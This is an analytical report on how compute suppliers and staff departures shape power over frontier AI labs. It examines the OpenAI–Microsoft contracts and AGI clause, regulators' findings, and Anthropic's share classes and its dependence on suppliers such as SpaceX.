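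People who have just left a frontier lab know a lot about what works, an advantage these sums don't include. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. If leavers could skip the experiments entirely, they would pay only for the final runs, and Discovery Loop's seed money would cover $500 million of final runs twice over. But their knowledge goes out of date as their old lab keeps experimenting.

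A good model that isn't at the frontier costs far less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model uses 41 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each word or fragment of text, and that its initial training covered about 45 trillion such fragments. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per fragment, so the total was

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations

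An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and would need nearly 8 million hours for this. At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour, that comes to about $21 million. The figure excludes experiments, failed runs and later stages of training, but it shows why a new lab can release a respectable model and still be far from able to match the leaders.

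To go further, founders need a supplier or lender to carry much of the cost. The Next Web (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the chips in Thinking Machines' deal with Nvidia are worth tens of billions of dollars. *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, in The Information, reports that investors negotiating a new round were prepared to value the lab at $40 billion or more. The chips may therefore be worth about as much as the company. A founder who left to escape a board's control could end up depending heavily on a single supplier.

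That dependence may grow if the top labs keep increasing their share of the world's compute, as Epoch AI expects, because newcomers would have less to choose from.

### Teams that join a larger company

Some founders then move their team into a company that already has the machines. In a hiring-and-licensing deal, the larger company hires the founders and many of their staff, and pays to license the start-up's technology. The start-up survives as a separate company, and its investors get some or all of their money back from the licence fee. These deals are quicker than an acquisition, and buyers may hope to avoid a merger review.

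In March 2024, Microsoft made a deal with Inflection, a lab that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had helped start. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which was large for the time, but it had little revenue to pay for the next cluster. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Suleyman took charge of a new division, Microsoft AI. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

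Google did something similar with Character.AI that August. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google in 2021 and built a popular chatbot company that trained its own models. Google hired both back, along with part of their research team, and reportedly paid $2.7 billion, a sum that included a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI said it would rely more on models that other companies had trained.

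In both deals the company continued to exist, but its most ambitious work moved to another company's data centres. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but its directors' duty to consider the public benefit didn't apply to the work Suleyman and his colleagues did at Microsoft. If OpenAI's staff had carried out their 2023 threat to join Microsoft, the result would have been much the same. The big difference is that Inflection and Character.AI agreed to their deals and were paid for them. A board that refused a deal would get no licence fee, though it could sue if departing staff used its models or trade secrets without permission.

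Regulators could in principle obstruct such a move. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger, but it cleared the deal. A lab's board can't rely on competition authorities to intervene, because they would do so to protect competition, not the lab's mission.

### Leaving in protest

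Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest in September 2026. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

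The case for leaving is that safety researchers help a lab even when they disagree with it. Their work makes it more capable and helps it release products, and their presence reassures customers, regulators and new recruits. After they leave, they can speak more freely and no longer have shares that rise in value when the lab speeds up.

The argument for staying is that the lab will continue anyway, and people who worry less will replace those who leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, remained there while publicly estimating a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Staff like Hubinger can test models before release and argue against a decision before it is final. The argument for staying is weaker if managers routinely ignore them, and staff with valuable shares have a reason to overestimate their influence.

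Whether a resignation slows the lab depends partly on how well compute can substitute for people. Suppose 100 researchers share 100,000 chips and ten of them leave. Each of the other 90 can now use about 1,111 chips instead of 1,000, which makes up for some of the loss. A standard way to model this is

output = (staff)ᵃ × (compute)¹⁻ᵃ

where a measures how much output depends on staff. Economists often estimate a from the share of costs that goes on staff, which Epoch AI put at 29 to 49 per cent for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. With a at 0.4, losing a tenth of the staff reduces output by only about 4 per cent. Losing half reduces it by 24 per cent, and losing 91 per cent, the proportion who signed the OpenAI letter in 2023, by about 62 per cent.

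The formula treats all researchers as equally useful, which they aren't, and leaves out the disruption of a sudden walkout. But Google's experience suggests that a lab can survive losing even its most senior people. Three months after both of Gemini's technical co-leads left, Gemini 4 Carbon was behind only OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on the Artificial Analysis index. Much of the work on that model was presumably finished before they left, so the effect of their departure may not have appeared yet.

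AI is also starting to do some of the research. Dean says that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its people are at least ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere. If he is even partly right, *a* will fall. If *a* were 0.2, losing half the staff would reduce output by about 13 per cent instead of 24. A smaller group could then found a lab if it had the chips, but its departure would do less harm to the lab it left.

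People who resign in protest can still affect a lab by what they reveal. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, and that attention could put outside pressure on the lab by leading to regulation or making it harder to hire. But resigning may weaken governance inside the company, because directors who don't run the lab depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong. Losing someone like Robinson would hurt a board that wanted to halt a model more than it would hurt the managers, who would still have the chips.

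## How did compute shift power between OpenAI and Microsoft?

Compute let Microsoft veto OpenAI's other suppliers and obstruct some of its business deals, but it did not let Microsoft decide which models OpenAI built. Between January 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI negotiated an end to most of those vetoes, helped by new suppliers that wanted its business. In exchange, OpenAI gave up money, shares, and a power over Microsoft that its nonprofit board had held for the sake of the mission.

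### What each contract let Microsoft do

The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling some of its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the contracts, which the companies have never published. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), at first only Microsoft could sell the technology the partnership produced. Microsoft could also appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the right ended in 2023.

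OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was slow. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that OpenAI's public code suggested the move was still under way in December 2020, 17 months after the deal. By then Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's use alone.

In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion. OpenAI (2023) announced that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud for its research, its products and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. The contract, which ran until 2030, obliged Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. Each company paid the other a share of some revenue, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its profits,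 up to a limit that FTC staff reported as $92 billion.

Microsoft could vote only on the matters investors usually vote on, while the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's strategy. But Microsoft could keep OpenAI from using a rival's machines without a vote, simply by refusing a waiver.

Exclusivity became a problem when Microsoft itself ran short of machines. In July 2024, it told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity". If Microsoft couldn't supply enough and OpenAI couldn't buy elsewhere, OpenAI would grow more slowly, and Microsoft hoped to profit from that growth. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI now had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity, but could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft declined to provide. The right can discourage rival suppliers even when Microsoft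 doesn't use it, because they might spend months preparing a deal that Microsoft then takes.

Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's plan to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others. OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services and kept its API exclusively on Azure.

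The next change came when OpenAI converted its commercial company into a public benefit corporation, a move Microsoft had some power to hold up. OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain influence, and the CMA classed that right as an investor protection. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft supported the conversion and would own about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft's licence would last until 2032, and OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft in turn gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI could run products other than its API on any cloud. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued.

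On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* puts that share at 20 per cent of what Microsoft earned selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, but their total was now capped.

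The table sets out what Microsoft could do under each set of terms without a vote of OpenAI's board.

| Terms from | Could block | Could delay | Could profit from |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Other clouds; OpenAI's own sales of the technology | Training, by building machines slowly | Sales of licensed technology; capped profit share |
| January 2023 | Other clouds; some deals with third parties | Training, by delivering supercomputers late | Cloud fees; revenue share; capped profit share |
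| January 2025 | Other clouds for the API | New capacity, while deciding whether to supply it; the restructuring | The same, with a larger Azure commitment |
| October 2025 | Other clouds for most API products | Little that the companies disclosed | 27% stake; $250 billion of Azure purchases; revenue share |
| April 2026 | No other cloud | Launches on other clouds, since products normally reach Azure first | 27% stake; Azure purchases; capped revenue share until 2030 |

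As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these terms let Microsoft choose what OpenAI trained. The CMA found that OpenAI decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft also had no announced right to overrule OpenAI's board if the board ordered a training run to stop.

### A power the board held over its supplier

One term in the early contracts favoured the board. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's website, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*, the nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms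 would not cover such a system.

If OpenAI's board had decided that a new model qualified as AGI, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models but had no right to sell the new one or build it into its own software. The directors could then have shared the model widely, restricted it or kept it in the laboratory, whichever they thought best for humanity. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that such a decision was the only risk to Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology through 2030.

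The clause had two serious weaknesses. If OpenAI had declared AGI while Azure was its exclusive cloud, it would have taken the model away from Microsoft but still needed Microsoft's machines to run it. The companies would probably also have gone to court over whether the model qualified as AGI.

The clause's other weakness was its definition of AGI. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to a December 2024 report by The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Under that definition, directors could not have invoked the clause merely because a model was alarmingly capable. Investors would also have been close to their maximum return before Microsoft lost anything, and OpenAI did not then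 expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it reached AGI, which conflicts with the other accounts.

According to OODA Loop's summary of press reports, Microsoft still pushed to remove the clause, while Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. But even an executive who thinks AGI is far off may not want a large business to depend on how a court would interpret the term.

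The October 2025 agreement kept the clause but removed most of its force. OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would also lose much less if the panel did so. Its exclusivity, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end, but it would keep its licence to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Two months later OpenAI announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

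A board that wants to keep a dangerous model out of commercial use in 2028 will therefore have less power to do so than it would have had under the original clause. It can still refuse to train or release the model. But Microsoft's licence may cover the model anyway, since the October terms included models intended only for internal use, at least until 2030 or a verified declaration of AGI. OpenAI mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI but did not describe them. The companies have not said whether Microsoft would have to respect a decision by OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release.

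Compute seems to have contributed to this loss indirectly. OpenAI needed compute, so it needed investors, and investors wanted returns that a board could not cancel. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI discussed dropping the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing. Altman said at the time that the company had not expected to need so much money and would have chosen a different structure if it had known. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold chips unless OpenAI dropped the clause.

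The clause may also have been a poor safety measure. It depended on one vague threshold, and it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to announce AGI early, since doing so would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. A narrower right to withhold a model that failed a safety test would have served the mission better. OpenAI has not announced that it got such a right in exchange.

### Influence or control?

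Microsoft's position can be described more precisely using the three levels of control over a company in British merger law. Someone with material influence can affect the company's policy (its strategic direction and behaviour in the market), for example by vetoing proposals. Someone with de facto control can determine that policy without holding a majority of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest, which normally means owning most of the voting shares. Moving to a higher level can count as a merger, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may review.

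The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, three weeks after Altman's dismissal and return. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the deadline for reviewing its acquisition of that influence had passed. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. On 5 March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not, though it found "a high level of material influence".

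The evidence on compute was mixed, and the CMA redacted much of it. OpenAI first argued that Microsoft had neither kind of power. In September 2024 it changed its position and gave examples of how Microsoft used its hold over five critical inputs, which the published decision doesn't name. The CMA found that supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on it. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA also drew a conclusion from a Microsoft strategy document of August 2023 about what Microsoft could do to OpenAI's supply of compute, but the published decision redacts the specific action.

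Microsoft's other contractual rights seem to have mattered too. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its product on OpenAI's API instead. But when Apple wanted to put ChatGPT into its devices, Microsoft appears to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal.

The CMA also reviewed internal documents about November 2023 and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that executives and staff had also pressured the board, and that Microsoft's views on the new directors were not decisive.

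The CMA concluded from several facts that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, partly from new investors, and had borrowed from banks. It also sold a business version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's own customers. The CMA gave particular weight to the new compute terms, which Microsoft had announced only six weeks before the decision. It did not say what it would have concluded if Azure had still been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, so the decision is only limited evidence of how much influence Microsoft had in 2023. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who instead saw the outcome as a sign that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator.

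The FTC's staff had already reported in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over information. Its staff didn't try to decide whether anyone had broken the law, and for most of the documents they quoted, they concealed which company had written them.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and shares of revenue, along with consultation rights and exclusive or preferential treatment that varied between partnerships. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on the investor's cloud, which the staff called circular spending. Amazon, for instance, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend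 at least $3 billion with Google. Both investors reportedly held non-voting shares.

At least one partnership effectively barred a lab from releasing a model on its own before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a bridge until its own models were competitive. The staff warned that long spending commitments, exclusive terms and software written for one company's chips could make it harder for a lab to leave its partner.

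In one of the documents, a cloud company wrote that building machines for its partner carried little risk, because if the lab couldn't pay, the company could resell the capacity or use it itself. The company is therefore less exposed to hold-up than the printer with a specially installed press.

The CMA had also looked at Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon in 2024 and took neither case further. It decided that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Amazon's investment did not qualify for review because Anthropic's British sales and the combined market share of Amazon and Anthropic were too small, which left the question of Amazon's influence largely unresolved.

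The distinction between influence and control can matter less to a lab's board than it does in merger law. The CMA asked whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's commercial policy as a whole. A supplier with far less power than that may still be able to block a particular board decision if carrying it out requires machines that only the supplier can provide.

### Amazon's offer

OpenAI quickly found other cloud providers once Microsoft relaxed its exclusivity. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) describes a deal in the summer of 2025 to run OpenAI's services on Google's cloud. In November, soon after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

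OpenAI and Amazon greatly expanded their partnership in February 2026. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's cloud would be the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents. The two companies would also develop a service on Amazon's cloud that ran on OpenAI's models.

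That was in tension with Microsoft's remaining rights, since Azure was still supposed to be the only cloud for OpenAI's API. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that Microsoft's fear of a breach of contract prompted the April renegotiation, which Altman and Nadella conducted personally. Microsoft complained but never sued. Foley describes the new agreement as officially approving what was already happening.

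Microsoft had good reasons to avoid a lawsuit. It owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, so damaging the company would have damaged its own investment. OpenAI also accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Given Amazon's offer, a long dispute might have pushed future orders to a competitor.

A simple bargaining model shows how the alternatives on each side affect the outcome. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft can produce something worth 100 together. Without Microsoft, OpenAI could produce r using other suppliers. Without OpenAI, Microsoft could earn m by renting its machines to someone else. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, OpenAI gets

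r + (100 − r − m)/2

With exclusivity, r is close to 0. If m is 20, OpenAI gets 40 and Microsoft 60. If new suppliers raise r to 50, OpenAI's share rises to 65 and Microsoft's falls to 35. But a worse shortage would let Microsoft rent out its machines more easily. If that raised m to 40 while r stayed at 50, OpenAI would get 55 and Microsoft 45. These invented numbers illustrate why a lab can gain from a second supplier and still lose part of that gain when chips become scarcer. A shortage may also reduce r, since the other suppliers have less capacity to spare.

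### Did OpenAI become independent?

OpenAI became much more independent in buying new capacity, because it can order its next data centre from Oracle, Amazon, Google or anyone else without asking Microsoft. The change is smaller for the machines it already uses. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, reports that Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in the following quarter. The annual total includes revenue-share payments, so it doesn't measure compute alone. Still, OpenAI was paying Microsoft more after exclusivity ended than before.

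Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. OpenAI provided about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in that quarter. Corden (2026), in Windows Central, cites an analysis of company filings that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 per cent. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, roughly three months of payments at that year's average rate. Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly by cutting OpenAI off.

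OpenAI also formed new ties to Amazon. Only Amazon's cloud offers its Trainium chips, so OpenAI would have to switch both cloud and chip to move that work elsewhere. Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier is similar to the right over the API that Microsoft gave up, but smaller in scale. Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in the same funding round as Amazon, has an exclusive arrangement for the Ohio campus.

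Amazon's remaining $35 billion investment in OpenAI might depend on the company either going public or reaching an undefined "AGI milestone", according to sources cited by The Information and relayed by Tom's Hardware. Under the old Microsoft clause, declaring AGI would have taken technology away from an investor, but if this report is right, reaching AGI could now release an investor's money. OpenAI's directors would then have a financial reason to agree that the company had reached AGI, whatever they thought the mission required.

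OpenAI has replaced one supplier that could obstruct almost all of its work with several that could each disrupt part of it. This is an improvement if the remaining suppliers have enough spare capacity to replace one that leaves, but they may not in a shortage.

The case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI without owning it is strongest for 2023. OpenAI could not legally use another cloud, could not have moved quickly even if its contract had allowed it, and had seen Microsoft offer jobs to its entire staff. The main evidence against this view is Microsoft's later concessions. Microsoft let OpenAI give Amazon the distribution of a major product and approved a data-centre project with Oracle, which a company that truly controlled OpenAI would probably not have done.

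Microsoft got something in return for those concessions. In January 2025 it got a bigger Azure commitment from OpenAI, and that October it got a large stake in the company, a longer licence and $250 billion of orders. In April 2026 it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and no longer had to worry about a declaration of AGI. Microsoft seems to have gradually traded away a strong bargaining position as rival suppliers made it less valuable, which fits the CMA's finding that it had influence over OpenAI but not control.

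The timing partly supports the idea that new suppliers forced the changes. The April 2026 concession clearly followed Amazon's offer, but Microsoft relaxed its rights in January 2025 on the same day OpenAI announced Stargate, and it gave up its right of first refusal that October before OpenAI signed its first big contract with Amazon. Competition authorities may also have contributed. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 under regulatory scrutiny, and the British and American inquiries were both open while the companies negotiated the January terms. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the April agreement would help distract regulators worried about lock-in.

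Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's use of other clouds came from its supply contract rather than its shares. In April 2026 it gave up its remaining exclusivity but kept its stake of about 27 per cent. Still, Microsoft had won that contract partly by investing when OpenAI had few other ways to pay for machines, and in October 2025 its rights as an investor helped it negotiate better terms.

The October agreement also changed what could happen in another staff revolt. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. Compute thresholds would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, but OpenAI described these as far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Microsoft would therefore be freer to support a breakaway team than it was in 2023, and a board could no longer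 assume that Amazon and Google would have no interest in one. But a walkout that ruined OpenAI would wipe out much of Microsoft's investment, so Microsoft would probably still prefer that the directors back down and the staff stay.

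## What can Anthropic's suppliers do to it, and can its trust resist them?

Anthropic's suppliers can withhold compute. They cannot take control of the company by voting, because most of their shares carry no votes. In spring 2027, SpaceX could take back perhaps a third or more of Anthropic's capacity on 90 days' notice, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no power of its own to prevent this. But SpaceX would lose its largest customer, and there is no public evidence that any supplier has yet changed an Anthropic decision about safety.

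### Who can vote

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What holders can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
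| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

If Amazon bought every Class A share on the market, it would have just under half of the general vote. The co-founders could still outvote it, and neither they nor Amazon could choose the trust's directors. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in the financial newsletter *Adding it Up*, Amazon has also agreed not to own more than 12 per cent of Anthropic, and Google not more than 14.99 per cent. If a supplier sold its Class N shares to an outsider, they would normally become voting Class A shares, but the co-founders would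 keep their 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

A supplier without votes can still influence a board, though. Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI in 2023, but it commented on candidates for the new board. Anthropic's suppliers could lobby the trustees or the co-founders in the same way. The trustees have no financial stake, so a fall in the share price wouldn't hurt them personally, but they might give way if they thought losing compute would damage the mission.

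The share classes also don't guarantee supply. The trust can elect directors who insist on better contracts, but it can't order Amazon to deliver chips.

### What the suppliers own, and what they sell

The table combines figures from Cape Fear Advisors and Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). The last column compares what Anthropic has committed to pay each supplier in a year with that supplier's total revenue.

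| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | What it supplies | Does it compete? | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Notes and non-voting shares that Amazon values at $238.7 billion | Cloud services and Trainium chips | Yes | 1.5% |
| Google | About 14% in June 2026 | Cloud services and TPUs | Yes | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Committed $5 billion in late 2025 | Cloud services | Yes | 2.1% |
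| Nvidia | Committed $10 billion in late 2025 | GPUs, through cloud companies | Reportedly developing rival open models | No figure |
| SpaceX | None reported | Nvidia GPUs in its own data centres | Yes, with Grok | 63% |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could lose Anthropic's payments with little harm. Damage to Amazon's stake in Anthropic would matter more, because the stake is worth more than twice the roughly $110 billion Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic but depends heavily on the rent Anthropic pays. All four companies therefore have a reason to keep Anthropic running, though Microsoft's is the weakest.

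A cloud company could hurt Anthropic without ending a contract. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). During a shortage, Anthropic might find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one.

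Suppliers also attach conditions to their funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets. If Anthropic's board delayed a model for safety reasons, the company might miss a revenue target and lose some of Google's funding, even if Google made no threat.

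Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, accepts up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but any that Anthropic issues during the agreement's "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent. Broadcom can therefore make a breach expensive without shutting off the chips.

### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX supplies Anthropic with a great deal of compute, and nobody has reported that it owns Anthropic shares, so its case helps separate the influence of compute from that of equity. SpaceX also trains a competing model, Grok, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, used to call Anthropic "Misanthropic".

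On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. In late May Musk wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. On those terms, the deal would be worth at most $7.5 billion unless the companies extended it, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

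SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, reconciles these accounts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes its terms, which let either side give notice only after the first three months. With 90 days' notice, the deal would last at least about 180 days, and payments would run to May 2029 if neither side cancelled. Quartz, citing Reuters, took Musk to mean 180 days followed by another 90, but the prospectus doesn't support that reading.

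The companies have since made the deal much bigger.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price at full capacity | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month, expected from December |
| Most that Anthropic could pay | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Either side can give notice from | About August 2026 | January 2027 on one agreement, March 2027 on the other |
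| Earliest end, after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

Little of the $120.5 billion is firmly committed. If both agreements ended on the earliest possible dates, Anthropic would pay the full rate for four to six months from December, or roughly $12 billion to $19 billion. The relationship could also grow. Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to *Musk* (Seyfferth, 2026). By comparison, Colossus 1 provides about 0.3 gigawatts.

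SpaceX has not filed the contracts publicly. In June its lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's business did not substantially depend on them. They argued that SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to others during the shortage or use it for its own models, and that either side could end the contracts on 90 days' notice.

That argument has weakened. By the third quarter Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, more than the US government did, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Google pays it about $920 million a month, and few other companies could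 take on capacity that costs $3.1 billion a month. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX has also arranged to lease up to $51.3 billion of GPUs on its own credit, so it can hardly afford to leave machines idle.

### Can Musk "reclaim the compute"?

After the May announcement, Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff, had been impressed by their efforts to make their AI good for humanity, and was then willing to lease them Colossus 1. He promised compute to other AI companies that took similar care, but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes the posts, assumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

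Outsiders don't know whether the contracts give SpaceX this right. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the formal announcement didn't mention it. The only termination term the companies have disclosed is 90 days' notice, but the contracts could contain other clauses.

The uncertainty matters most until the notice periods open in January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX can end the agreements for any reason, including a disagreement about what harms humanity, without having to prove anything. A right to reclaim the compute would then mainly let it act faster. Even without that right, SpaceX could switch the machines off and leave Anthropic to sue, much as the printer in Klein and colleagues' example could remove a press before a court intervened.

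In May Musk also promised a "reasonable off-ramp", though he warned that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very tight. In July he said he would not sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). These are public promises, not contract terms, and Musk has changed his mind about Anthropic before. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg in May that the deal had an 80 per cent chance of surviving two years and that the main risk was Musk, not the wording of the contract.

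### What if SpaceX gave notice?

Suppose SpaceX cancelled both agreements as soon as it could. By the end of May 2027, Anthropic would lose compute for which it had been paying $3.1 billion a month. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that Anthropic's longer-term commitments to other suppliers come to about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's spending on compute would therefore be about

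3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 3.8) ≈ 45 per cent

Its share of the computing would be smaller, because Anthropic states that compute on short contracts costs "significantly more" than compute on long ones. Anthropic hasn't published the difference. If SpaceX charged 50 per cent more for the same work, $3.1 billion would buy what $2.1 billion buys elsewhere, and its share would be

2.1 ÷ (2.1 + 3.8) ≈ 35 per cent

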